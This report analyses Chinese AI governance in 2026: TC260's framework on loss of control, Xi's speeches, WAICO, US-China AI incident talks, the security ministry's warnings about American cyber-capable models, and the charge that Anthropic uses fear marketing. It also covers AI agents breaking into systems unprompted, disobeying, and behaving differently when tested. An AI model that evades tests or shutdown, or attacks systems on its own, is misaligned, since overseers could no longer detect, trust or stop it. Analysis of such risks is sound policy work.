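The framework leaves room for mistakes and sets stricter measures for higher-graded risks, but its fifth principle, on "preventing loss of control", allows no trade-off. For example, a city could accept a traffic system that sometimes causes jams, but not one that nobody can switch off, however much time it saves drivers.

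Chinese specialists don't always put development ahead of safety so plainly. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a Fudan University report, describes a new stage of "equal emphasis on development and security" and calls security risks a bottom line. But it finds that promoting development has become the central theme of national AI policies worldwide, and that Western governments have also played down safety. Chinese officials can therefore point out that their priorities are fairly ordinary.

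### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave the fullest public version of the argument on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Near the beginning he listed four questions "posed by our times", which TC260 cites in the preface to version 3.0. The official English version, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), gives them roughly as follows:

- How should people get along with "thinking machines"?
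- How can they ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions?
- How can governance adapt to the ethical problems that technology creates?
- How can everyone benefit from AI when the divide keeps widening?

The last question is about access to AI rather than its safety. In his recommendations, Xi addressed innovation and open source before risk. He also spoke about cultural diversity and international cooperation.

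The speech's section on risk is very close to the framework. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same four measures that TC260 lists in its fifth principle. TC260 may have taken the list from the speech, or both may come from older official wording. Xi also warned of "inherent and secondary risks", two categories that TC260 had already used in 2025.

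Towards the end, Xi said that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Refining measures means improving them while development continues, so he was warning about AI without giving a reason to pause it. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with speed and stability.

*Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, collected specialists' reactions. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. At a Politburo study session in January, he had raised the danger only in relation to future technologies in general.

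Arcesati doubted that the speech showed concern about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what people want. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Communist Party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to use a broader idea of human control that includes people keeping their judgement and power. On that view, a judge who always signs the sentence an AI recommends has lost some control even if the AI obeys every command.

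Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI. It has moved up as Chinese models have approached the frontier. Lu thought China's wish to lead globally gave it a reason to engage with other countries' concerns, but left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

A speech like this is good evidence of the agreed public line. Ministries, companies and local officials will treat it as guidance, and drafters can safely quote it. It is much weaker evidence of what Xi believes. He could have given it to reassure people while privately thinking that AI might well escape control, or to look responsible while thinking the danger was remote.

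Actions would be more informative than statements because they require giving something up. Kendra Schaefer of the research company Trivium China expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Delaying a popular model because it had failed a shutdown test would show more concern about control than another speech would.

### From an initiative to an organization

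Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for countries to develop AI for good, to test and manage systems according to their level of risk, and to give developing countries a larger say. It also says that AI should always remain under human control. China took this position publicly before it published any version of the framework.

China has since built several projects on the initiative. Xi listed three of them in Shanghai: a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, a plan to carry out that work, and a scheme for international cooperation on using AI. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and China had released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, Geopolitechs reported.

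Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The German broadcaster DW also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts 12 Asian and 10 African signatories. Before July 2026, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. By September, Singapore was considering an invitation, The Straits Times reported.

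WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) says that WAICO will be guided by the purposes of the UN Charter and will uphold extensive consultation. These principles do not give it enforcement powers. If a laboratory in one member state lost control of a model, WAICO could bring governments together to consult, but it would need a much stronger mandate to inspect the laboratory or order it to stop.

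WAICO is also limited because the United States, home to most of the leading closed models, has not joined. Schaefer sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She noted that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies had not been particularly successful. But she thought this offer was more attractive than most, because many poorer countries cannot afford the best American models and distrust institutions they didn't help to build.

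Much of what China offers these countries is development aid. Xi promised 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather warning system. Flood warnings could save many lives in a country with few weather stations, but they are unrelated to whether AI stays under control. Joining WAICO for such benefits does not amount to endorsing China's view of the risks.

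### Statements at the United Nations

At the UN in August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, said that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. At the UN in September, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race.

The first statement commits China to very little, because faster research into a law might not produce a draft within a year, and the cabinet has backed away from a planned draft before. The second statement is about how governments use AI against one another. A missile system could follow its operators' commands and still help start a war if it misread a radar signal and they believed the result.

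### Talks with Washington

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow (2026) wrote in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Their negotiators met in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls these talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, although the Biden administration held one in Geneva in 2024. The negotiators discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warning, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

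Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the White House he again called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on it (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two governments still agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

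The White House called these a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text said "AI" throughout. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean the talks are about machines that surpass people.

An incident channel would help governments distinguish an attack ordered by a state from one an AI model carried out on its own. If an unreleased American model broke into a hospital network in Chengdu, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers, with no sign that the model had acted without orders. American officials could call promptly to explain what the model was and how to block it, which might keep China from retaliating.

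The call would help only if the Chinese side believed it. A government that had ordered the attack might also blame a runaway model, and Chinese officials would have no quick way to tell the difference. They might trust the warning more if it came before they had discovered the break-in, or if it included technical details they could check.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel for timely warnings of serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

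In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested a more detailed agenda. China and the United States would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens to a side that doesn't report. The article also suggested giving other countries a voice.

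The first item is essentially TC260's grading problem, but between countries. If American officials call a model out of control only if it resists shutdown, while Chinese officials use *shikong* for any agent that misbehaves, China would expect far more warnings than it received and might suspect a cover-up.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day, he said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects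 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

Bessent described a more specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua does not mention this in its account of the meeting, so the public evidence for it comes only from the American side. "Involved" could also mean anything from a general studying the evidence for an hour to an officer approving a list of targets in ten seconds.

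Public reports leave it unclear whether the two sides held the November round of the AI dialogue before the month ended. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, was still suggesting topics for future talks, and according to a caption with his article, the next round was set for November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United States and China still compete over chips despite cooperating on AI safety. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In September, TC260 had added a cut-off of services to its entry on export controls. China addresses safety and access to technology together in its public statements. In his July speech, Xi called for AI to stay under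 human control and, in the next sentence, opposed stretching the idea of national security too far in AI.

### How highly Chinese institutions rank loss of control

The medium-to-low priority for loss of control mentioned earlier comes from CAICT, a state institute. In a November 2025 report, it proposed setting priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. The table shows AI Safety in China's summary of the results.

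| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms that current systems already cause | High | High | Not specified | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |

CAICT called for long-term monitoring of loss-of-control risks and technical preparation for them as AI becomes more capable. A ministry with 20 inspectors could still reasonably assign most of them to check for data leaks this year.

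The ranking depends heavily on how one combines the factors, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical chatbot leak costs 10 million yuan and 20 happen each year, costing 200 million yuan in total. A disaster that would cost 10 trillion yuan and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year has an expected annual cost of 1 billion yuan, five times as much. Multiplying severity by likelihood would put the disaster first. Low maturity is also a doubtful reason to wait, because changing a design often costs less before millions of people depend on it.

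TC260 used stronger wording in 2026. It said AI has begun to improve itself, listed disobedience as a defect in current models, and included human survival among the interests that governance must protect. Its grading principle leaves out likelihood, so a catastrophic risk would not get a lower grade for seeming unlikely.

CAICT's low ranking covers only a future general intelligence, which narrows the contrast. Under the same method, CAICT could have ranked today's misbehaving agents higher. The two bodies also have different superiors. CAICT works under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which promotes the industry, while the CAC guides the framework. CAICT published its ranking eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face and may have since changed its estimate of the likelihood.

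Other experts close to the government have wanted to go further. In November 2025, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts wrote a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes. They warned of dangers to human survival and proposed international emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments or halt the use of a model. But AI Safety in China noted that official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. This suggests that the experts had raised these dangers at a government forum but had not yet won much attention from the leaders there.

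### What step-by-step control needs

Gradual management has worked for many technologies. Engineers made aircraft safer by investigating each crash and then changing designs, pilot training and airport rules. This method relies on conditions that AI may not meet.

The official view that AI is a manageable risk depends on small failures coming before large ones. Events in the summer of 2026 give this view some support, since models broke into real systems, nobody permanently lost control, and drafters could discuss such cases in September. But in TC260's own 2025 scenario of a sudden leap in intelligence, the small failures would come too late to help, or never come.

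People also have to notice the failures and report them honestly. A developer can miss a problem if its model behaves differently when it detects a test, and can conceal a known problem from the regulator. The details of the incident-reporting channel, such as deadlines and penalties, therefore matter more than the leaders' shared interest in guardrails.

The response also has to keep pace with the technology, and yearly revisions of the framework may be too slow if AI speeds up its own development.

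Finally, someone must have the power to stop a dangerous system and be willing to use that power. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that the State Council should have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI. He wanted strict conditions to prevent abuse, and he rejected the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. In practice, Chinese officials could probably stop a domestic company without such a law. The law would mainly help by settling beforehand who decides and on what evidence, because officials who have promoted a product may hesitate to withdraw it after a first, uncertain warning.

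### Speed and stability

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, makes these conditions harder to meet. The plan makes AI use one of its main development strategies, and manufacturers face pressure to digitalize their processes, as The News International reported. Yao describes the plan's aim as joint innovation in models, chips, cloud computing and applications.

Accidents can increase even as AI agents become safer, if adoption grows fast enough. Suppose a province has 1 million agents in 2026, and one in 10,000 causes a serious accident each year, for a total of 100 accidents. If by 2030 the accident rate has fallen by half but the province has 10 million agents, it will have 500 accidents a year.

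An official could reply that people also learn from wide use. Investigators with 500 accidents to study will find patterns they would miss with five, and many of the accidents will be minor. Chinese regulators could also phase adoption, moving quickly in shops and more slowly in hospitals and power stations. The May 2026 opinions on agents already treat sensitive fields more strictly than office work. This is probably the strongest argument for managing AI in steps, and it holds as long as the accidents stay small and separate.

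Shutting down an AI system works less well when many organizations use the same model. If 300 hospitals use one agent to run admissions and it starts to disobey, the health ministry can order them all to switch it off. In the first year, the hospitals could go back to their old procedures by the afternoon. Five years later, they may have no staff who remember how to admit patients without the agent, and the ministry might leave it running while engineers look for the fault.

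## State security statements about American AI models

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a more adversarial account of AI risk. Chen, whose ministry runs China's intelligence service and secret police, wrote mostly about what other countries could do to China with AI. His article appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine managed by the CAC, the regulator behind the framework.

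### Six risks and a list of demands

The article's title calls for a "strong security barrier" for AI, in the translation by Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen starts with eight points drawn from Xi's statements, including that AI is a strategic industry, that China should rely on itself, and that innovation is the driving force while security is the baseline.

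He then lists six risks. The table follows the Chinese text in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), and its last column gives the closest entry in TC260's framework.

| Chen's risk | What he describes | Closest entry in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and bots to spread rumours cheaply | "Cognitive warfare" (2024 version) |
| Cyberattack and defence | AI finds flaws, writes malware and links the steps of an attack | Automated attacks and lagging defences |
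| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users type secrets into foreign products | Confidential documents pasted into chatbots (2024 version) |
| Technological monopoly | Leading countries hold others back with export lists, technical standards and closed models | Supply cut-offs by "individual countries" |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility and outdated laws | Bias, poisoning and unexplainable decisions |
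| Warfare | AI becomes a key actor on the battlefield, as in the US-Israeli war with Iran | Access to weapons knowledge (2024 version) |

In nearly all of the six items on Chen's list, a person or a government is behind the harm. None is about AI disobeying people or escaping their control. The ministry knew of that problem, since it had published its own account of the Hugging Face break-in on 5 August.

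Chen puts political security first, noting that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June. He worries that adversaries will use the same technology to turn them against the Communist Party. Bloomberg's report *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026) calls Chen's article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. It adds that Chen ignored the calls by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down.

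Chen doesn't call for slowing down AI development either. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants closer coordination between government departments, stronger security reviews, a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and specific laws on AI research, development, use and oversight. Most of these requests would fit in a TC260 document. The one that seems most typical of a security ministry is for more research into chips, software and the basic principles of AI, which would make China's AI more powerful as well as safer.

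### Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Chen cites the American models Claude Mythos, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, from OpenAI, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He says cybersecurity has entered a phase of "vulnerability industrialization", in which AI finds software flaws in bulk instead of experts finding them one at a time.

Chen said the danger to China's critical infrastructure came from "some countries and organizations" that can now quickly find many flaws, connect them into a path through a network and complete a complicated attack. Press summaries said it came from the models themselves. As Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

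Both companies restricted access. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, a consortium of dozens of organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. The members named in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* are all American companies, including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview for defenders.

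A hypothetical example shows why a country without such a model might worry. A Chinese power company runs a control program with 100 undiscovered flaws. A foreign attacker's model finds 30 of them in a week. The company's engineers, searching by hand, find and fix five. If both searches are random, only one or two of those five will be among the attacker's 30, so the attacker can still use 28 or 29. With a similar model, the company could also find about 30 flaws, probably including many of the same ones.

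Project Glasswing also protects some Chinese organizations, since Microsoft's customers in Shanghai, for example, can install its fixes. But an American consortium has little reason to examine software that only Chinese organizations use, even though attackers may have strong reasons to do so. China's effort to replace foreign software could therefore leave its most sensitive systems with the least help from the best American models.

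After a patch is published, attackers can exploit the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. In October, Xinhua's *深读丨AI挖出互联网大漏洞，个人信息还安全吗？* (2026) reported on a serious flaw, found with AI, in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. While governments and companies hurried to install the patch or took their sites offline, the number of attacks using the flaw rose into the millions. Most were probably automated attempts, so the figure doesn't mean millions of break-ins. Still, a small hospital that takes three weeks to install a patch is exposed if attackers can exploit the flaw within an afternoon.

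### How capable the models were

The best published result for Mythos comes from The Last Ones, an AISI network that no model had beaten before. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. NSFOCUS's *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026) reports that Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

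With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average is more informative because it uses all ten attempts, and it suggests that Mythos usually got well into the network even when it failed. The network had a path planted for the attacker, so a real power company's network might be harder to enter. NSFOCUS is a Chinese company that sells cyber defences, though the results it cites are not its own.

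These results soon became outdated. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's harder network on every attempt, so Chen was right about the direction of change.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin writes that reports of software flaws had since reached record levels, but that nobody had yet observed a matching rise in attacks. Defenders could have been finding most of the flaws, or attackers could have been saving the ones they found for later.

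The same month, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used an American model, Claude, to run an "autonomous vulnerability research program" and had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. It identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Keeping a model closed evidently does not stop everyone in China from using it. But Anthropic could see what the group was doing, which the developer of a downloaded model could not have done.

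### A Chinese model for Chinese defenders

In June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, responded to the imbalance by calling for a "Chinese Mythos" and presented two products, an agent that looks for flaws and an automated defence system (新浪网's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026)). In October, the flaw-finding agent became the first to pass the state institute CAICT's 12-requirement assessment, which covers the variety of targets, the complexity of tasks, automation and accuracy, according to 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026). The result cannot be used to compare the agent with Mythos, because the two took different tests.

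The CAC also wants AI used for defense. Wang Jingtao, its deputy head, told a forum during Cybersecurity Week that AI-driven attacks had become a key variable in national cybersecurity. 经济日报's *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (2026) reported his warning, then described several products from Chinese security companies and quoted an executive at one of them on using "AI against AI". These companies benefit from alarm about American models, which is a reason to check their claims, though the claims may still be true.

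Open-weight models are a cheaper response. If a security team runs one on its own computers, no foreign company can refuse the team an account or cut it off during a crisis, and the team doesn't have to send records of its weaknesses abroad.

The Hugging Face break-in, in which American agents attacked an American company, illustrates this argument. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face said it had analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

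The case fits TC260's complaint that closed models' safeguards are bad at telling one situation from another. An investigator has to ask how malicious code got past a password check, a question a criminal might also ask.

The example is better evidence for open weights than for Chinese AI. Hugging Face said the problem was the restrictions, so an equally capable American open-weight model might have worked just as well. Hugging Face's business is hosting downloadable models, so it also has an interest in showing their value. A closed model need not refuse this kind of work either, and OpenAI had announced its version for defenders two months before the break-in. But that version is available only to users OpenAI approves, and a Chinese power company could hardly count on approval.

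### Copies without a supervisor

The objection to open weights is that attackers get the same advantages. If GLM-5.2 will explain malicious code to Hugging Face, it may well explain it to an attacker, and Z.AI cannot see who is asking.

The number of copies makes oversight harder still. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that developers have built more than 170,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. An inspector who spent one hour on each would need about 85 working years. Most are surely harmless, but the inspector can't tell which ones are dangerous without looking. The same article cites MIT and Hugging Face research that found Chinese open models made up 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones. China's success with open models therefore means that more of the unsupervised copies are Chinese.

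Reuters noted that, under Chinese standards, outside bodies and security researchers would test and audit open models. An audit can stop a dangerous model from spreading only if it happens before release.

Chen's article does not resolve this problem. He attacks "closed-source ecosystems" as a tool of monopoly, but if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos, the hostile forces he fears could have downloaded them the same day. His passage on leaks also criticizes open-source agents such as "Lobster", which became a sensation in China in early 2026, because outsiders could take control of a user's device or obtain private data.

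### A spy chief and a standards committee

TC260's cybersecurity entries cover much of what concerns Chen, including attackers who need less skill, defences that no longer work and an imbalance of capabilities, but they don't name Mythos, OpenAI or the United States. They also include attacks that an agent starts without orders, which are not among Chen's six risks.

The difference fits each body's job. The ministry has to catch spies and protect the Party's rule, so it asks who is behind an attack. TC260 writes advice that companies anywhere can follow. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the framework's first version as applying mainly to the private sector rather than the government, and 经济日报's *以安全治理护航人工智能产业创新* (2026) presented version 3.0 as protection for industrial innovation. If an engineer in Wuhan pastes a turbine design into an American chatbot, for example, TC260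 would want the company to have better rules for handling data, while the ministry would want to know whether a foreign agency now has the design.

The aims of a standards committee and an intelligence service could conflict when a new software flaw is discovered. The committee wants the software's maker to know as soon as possible, while an intelligence service, whether American or Chinese, may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it. Martin notes that Chen did not discuss China's own offensive operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Martin also cites leaked documents that appear to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure.

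Other parts of the government have publicly supported disclosure. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission said that developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also wanted countries to coordinate how they reveal and respond to flaws. A good test of this policy would be whether a Chinese laboratory promptly told an American company about a flaw that the laboratory's model had found in the company's software.

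### China's own export controls

China has also begun to treat its own models as a security matter. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

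The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad, but not letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A company in Hangzhou would come under the controls if it installed a restricted model on a customer's servers in Malaysia, but not if the customer used the model over the internet. This is sensible for security, because the company can cut off an online customer who starts using the model to attack banks but can't take back an installed copy. American laboratories can give the same reason for selling access to their best models without releasing the weights.

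The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Even a simplified licence could give officials a last chance to examine a model before its weights left the country. But if the licence were a formality, the company in Hangzhou might be able to release a model publicly even though it could not freely install that model for a customer.

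The controls are somewhat inconsistent with China's complaints about American ones. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) reports that Xi's July speech opposed placing one country's security above that of others in AI. Chen accused other countries of using national security as a pretext for restricting technology. Chinese officials can reply that their draft is narrower and largely leaves open models alone. They may also want leverage, since the United States still limits China's access to chips. The draft is therefore fairly good evidence that Beijing sees advanced models as strategic assets, but weaker evidence that it fears what the models might do.

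## Chinese commentary on American warnings as fear marketing

During 2026, many commentators in China, including state media, scholars and engineers, accused American AI companies, above all Anthropic, of stirring up fear to attract investors, weaken competitors or contain China. Americans had made much of this argument first. The phrase closest to "fear marketing" (恐惧营销) came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) quotes him.

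### The charge before September

In a BBC article from the spring, critics said that AI companies advertise their products as a possible danger to humanity and so distract people from present harms, such as pollution and poor working conditions. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reported that the linguist Emily Bender called this part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". In June, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing".

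The first Chinese attacks were about a policy paper that Anthropic published on 14 May, not about fear marketing. The paper described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months and sets the rules for AI. In the other, the two countries are roughly level. To bring about the first scenario, Anthropic recommended tighter controls on chips, less Chinese access to American models and more promotion of American AI abroad.

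The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily replied to the paper on 10 June with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*. The article called the paper closer to lobbying than research and blamed it on Anthropic's high prices, which it put at two to three times OpenAI's and dozens of times DeepSeek's for the same amount of text. The article accused Anthropic of disparaging a competitor and had little to do with fear of AI itself.

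A week later, the Fudan scholars came closer to accusing Anthropic of marketing. They were responding to *When AI builds itself*, a 4 June report in which the company warned that AI might be able to develop its own successors within two years. Anthropic wanted the leading laboratories to have a way to slow down or pause together. The scholars pointed out that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing three days earlier.

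Officials were more restrained. On 5 June, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*).

State media did not always treat American warnings as a trick, either. On 10 September, a Chinese news site carried a report from the Global Times, a nationalist state tabloid, on three Anthropic researchers who feared that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The passage that Cowhig translated relays their warning without questioning their motives. The paper became much more hostile four days later, after Anthropic's chief executive gave a warning that was also about China.

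### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Dario Amodei wrote that the leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" to give people more time to manage the risks. Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Amodei added that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, and that the United States and other countries should try to bring China under similar limits.

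The essay also proposed holding China back in the meantime. Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. He expected these measures to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

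Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking both cooperation and a larger lead. The two are compatible, though, if one accepts Amodei's aims. If American laboratories are 12 months ahead and work at half speed for a year while Chinese ones continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to six months. If export controls also halve the Chinese pace, the lead stays at 12 months. The controls would therefore let American companies slow down without losing any of their lead.

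By the same arithmetic, Chinese companies would lose half a year of progress to the Americans' extra caution without having agreed to anything. Cooperation would come later, when they were further behind.

### The replies of 14 September

When a reporter asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance. He called for open and inclusive development. The Associated Press quoted "fear-mongering" in its headline, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

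Guo's answer concerned fear of China and did not accuse Anthropic of marketing, so it doesn't show that the ministry considers warnings about uncontrolled AI false. While Amodei was asking for China to have less access to AI, China was offering other countries more. At the same briefing, Guo described Xi's proposals at that weekend's BRICS summit, including an open-source AI community for member states, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026).

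The Global Times went further in an editorial, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development". But it also used a danger Amodei had described to argue against his plan, saying that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

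The newspaper's separate news report also cited commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics specialist who had once worked with Amodei, said companies gain from making AI look powerful and mysterious, because governments and investors then treat them as "strategic infrastructure". Liu still thought people should take the long-term risks seriously.

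Citing the Global Times report, Stan (2026) wrote in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry had called Amodei's essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony. But according to that report, the ministry was responding to American accusations of distillation and commented a few days before the essay was published, so it was probably not referring to the essay.

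### Do the warnings sell products?

The first argument for this charge is timing. The June filing was one coincidence, and a second came in September, when Amodei's essay appeared the day after the press reported Anthropic's plans to raise 100 billion dollars on the stock market. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, suggested in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that the company could now present slower revenue growth as responsible leadership.

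Two coincidences are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic issues warnings often. About five in every 1,000 words that the company and Amodei published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman, according to a Financial Times count in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). If a company published one major warning a month and its listing involved eight newsworthy steps in a year, about two of the 12 warnings would fall within three days of a step by chance alone.

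The content of the warnings is better evidence. In its June report, Anthropic supported its concern about self-improving AI by disclosing that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software. That number can impress both an engineer who worries about losing control and an investor who wants faster software development. The Fudan scholars argue that Anthropic was demonstrating technical leadership while describing a danger. It's hard to see how it could have avoided this, since any proof that a model's abilities are dangerous also proves that it has those abilities.

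Critics also point to Anthropic's conduct. The Global Times lists its agreements for computing power, worth 35 billion dollars with one supplier, 45 billion with another and more than 100 billion with Amazon. Anthropic also released two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after the June report. The company answers that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little because competitors would overtake it. This position is consistent, but it is also convenient because it lets Anthropic keep competing while it warns about the race.

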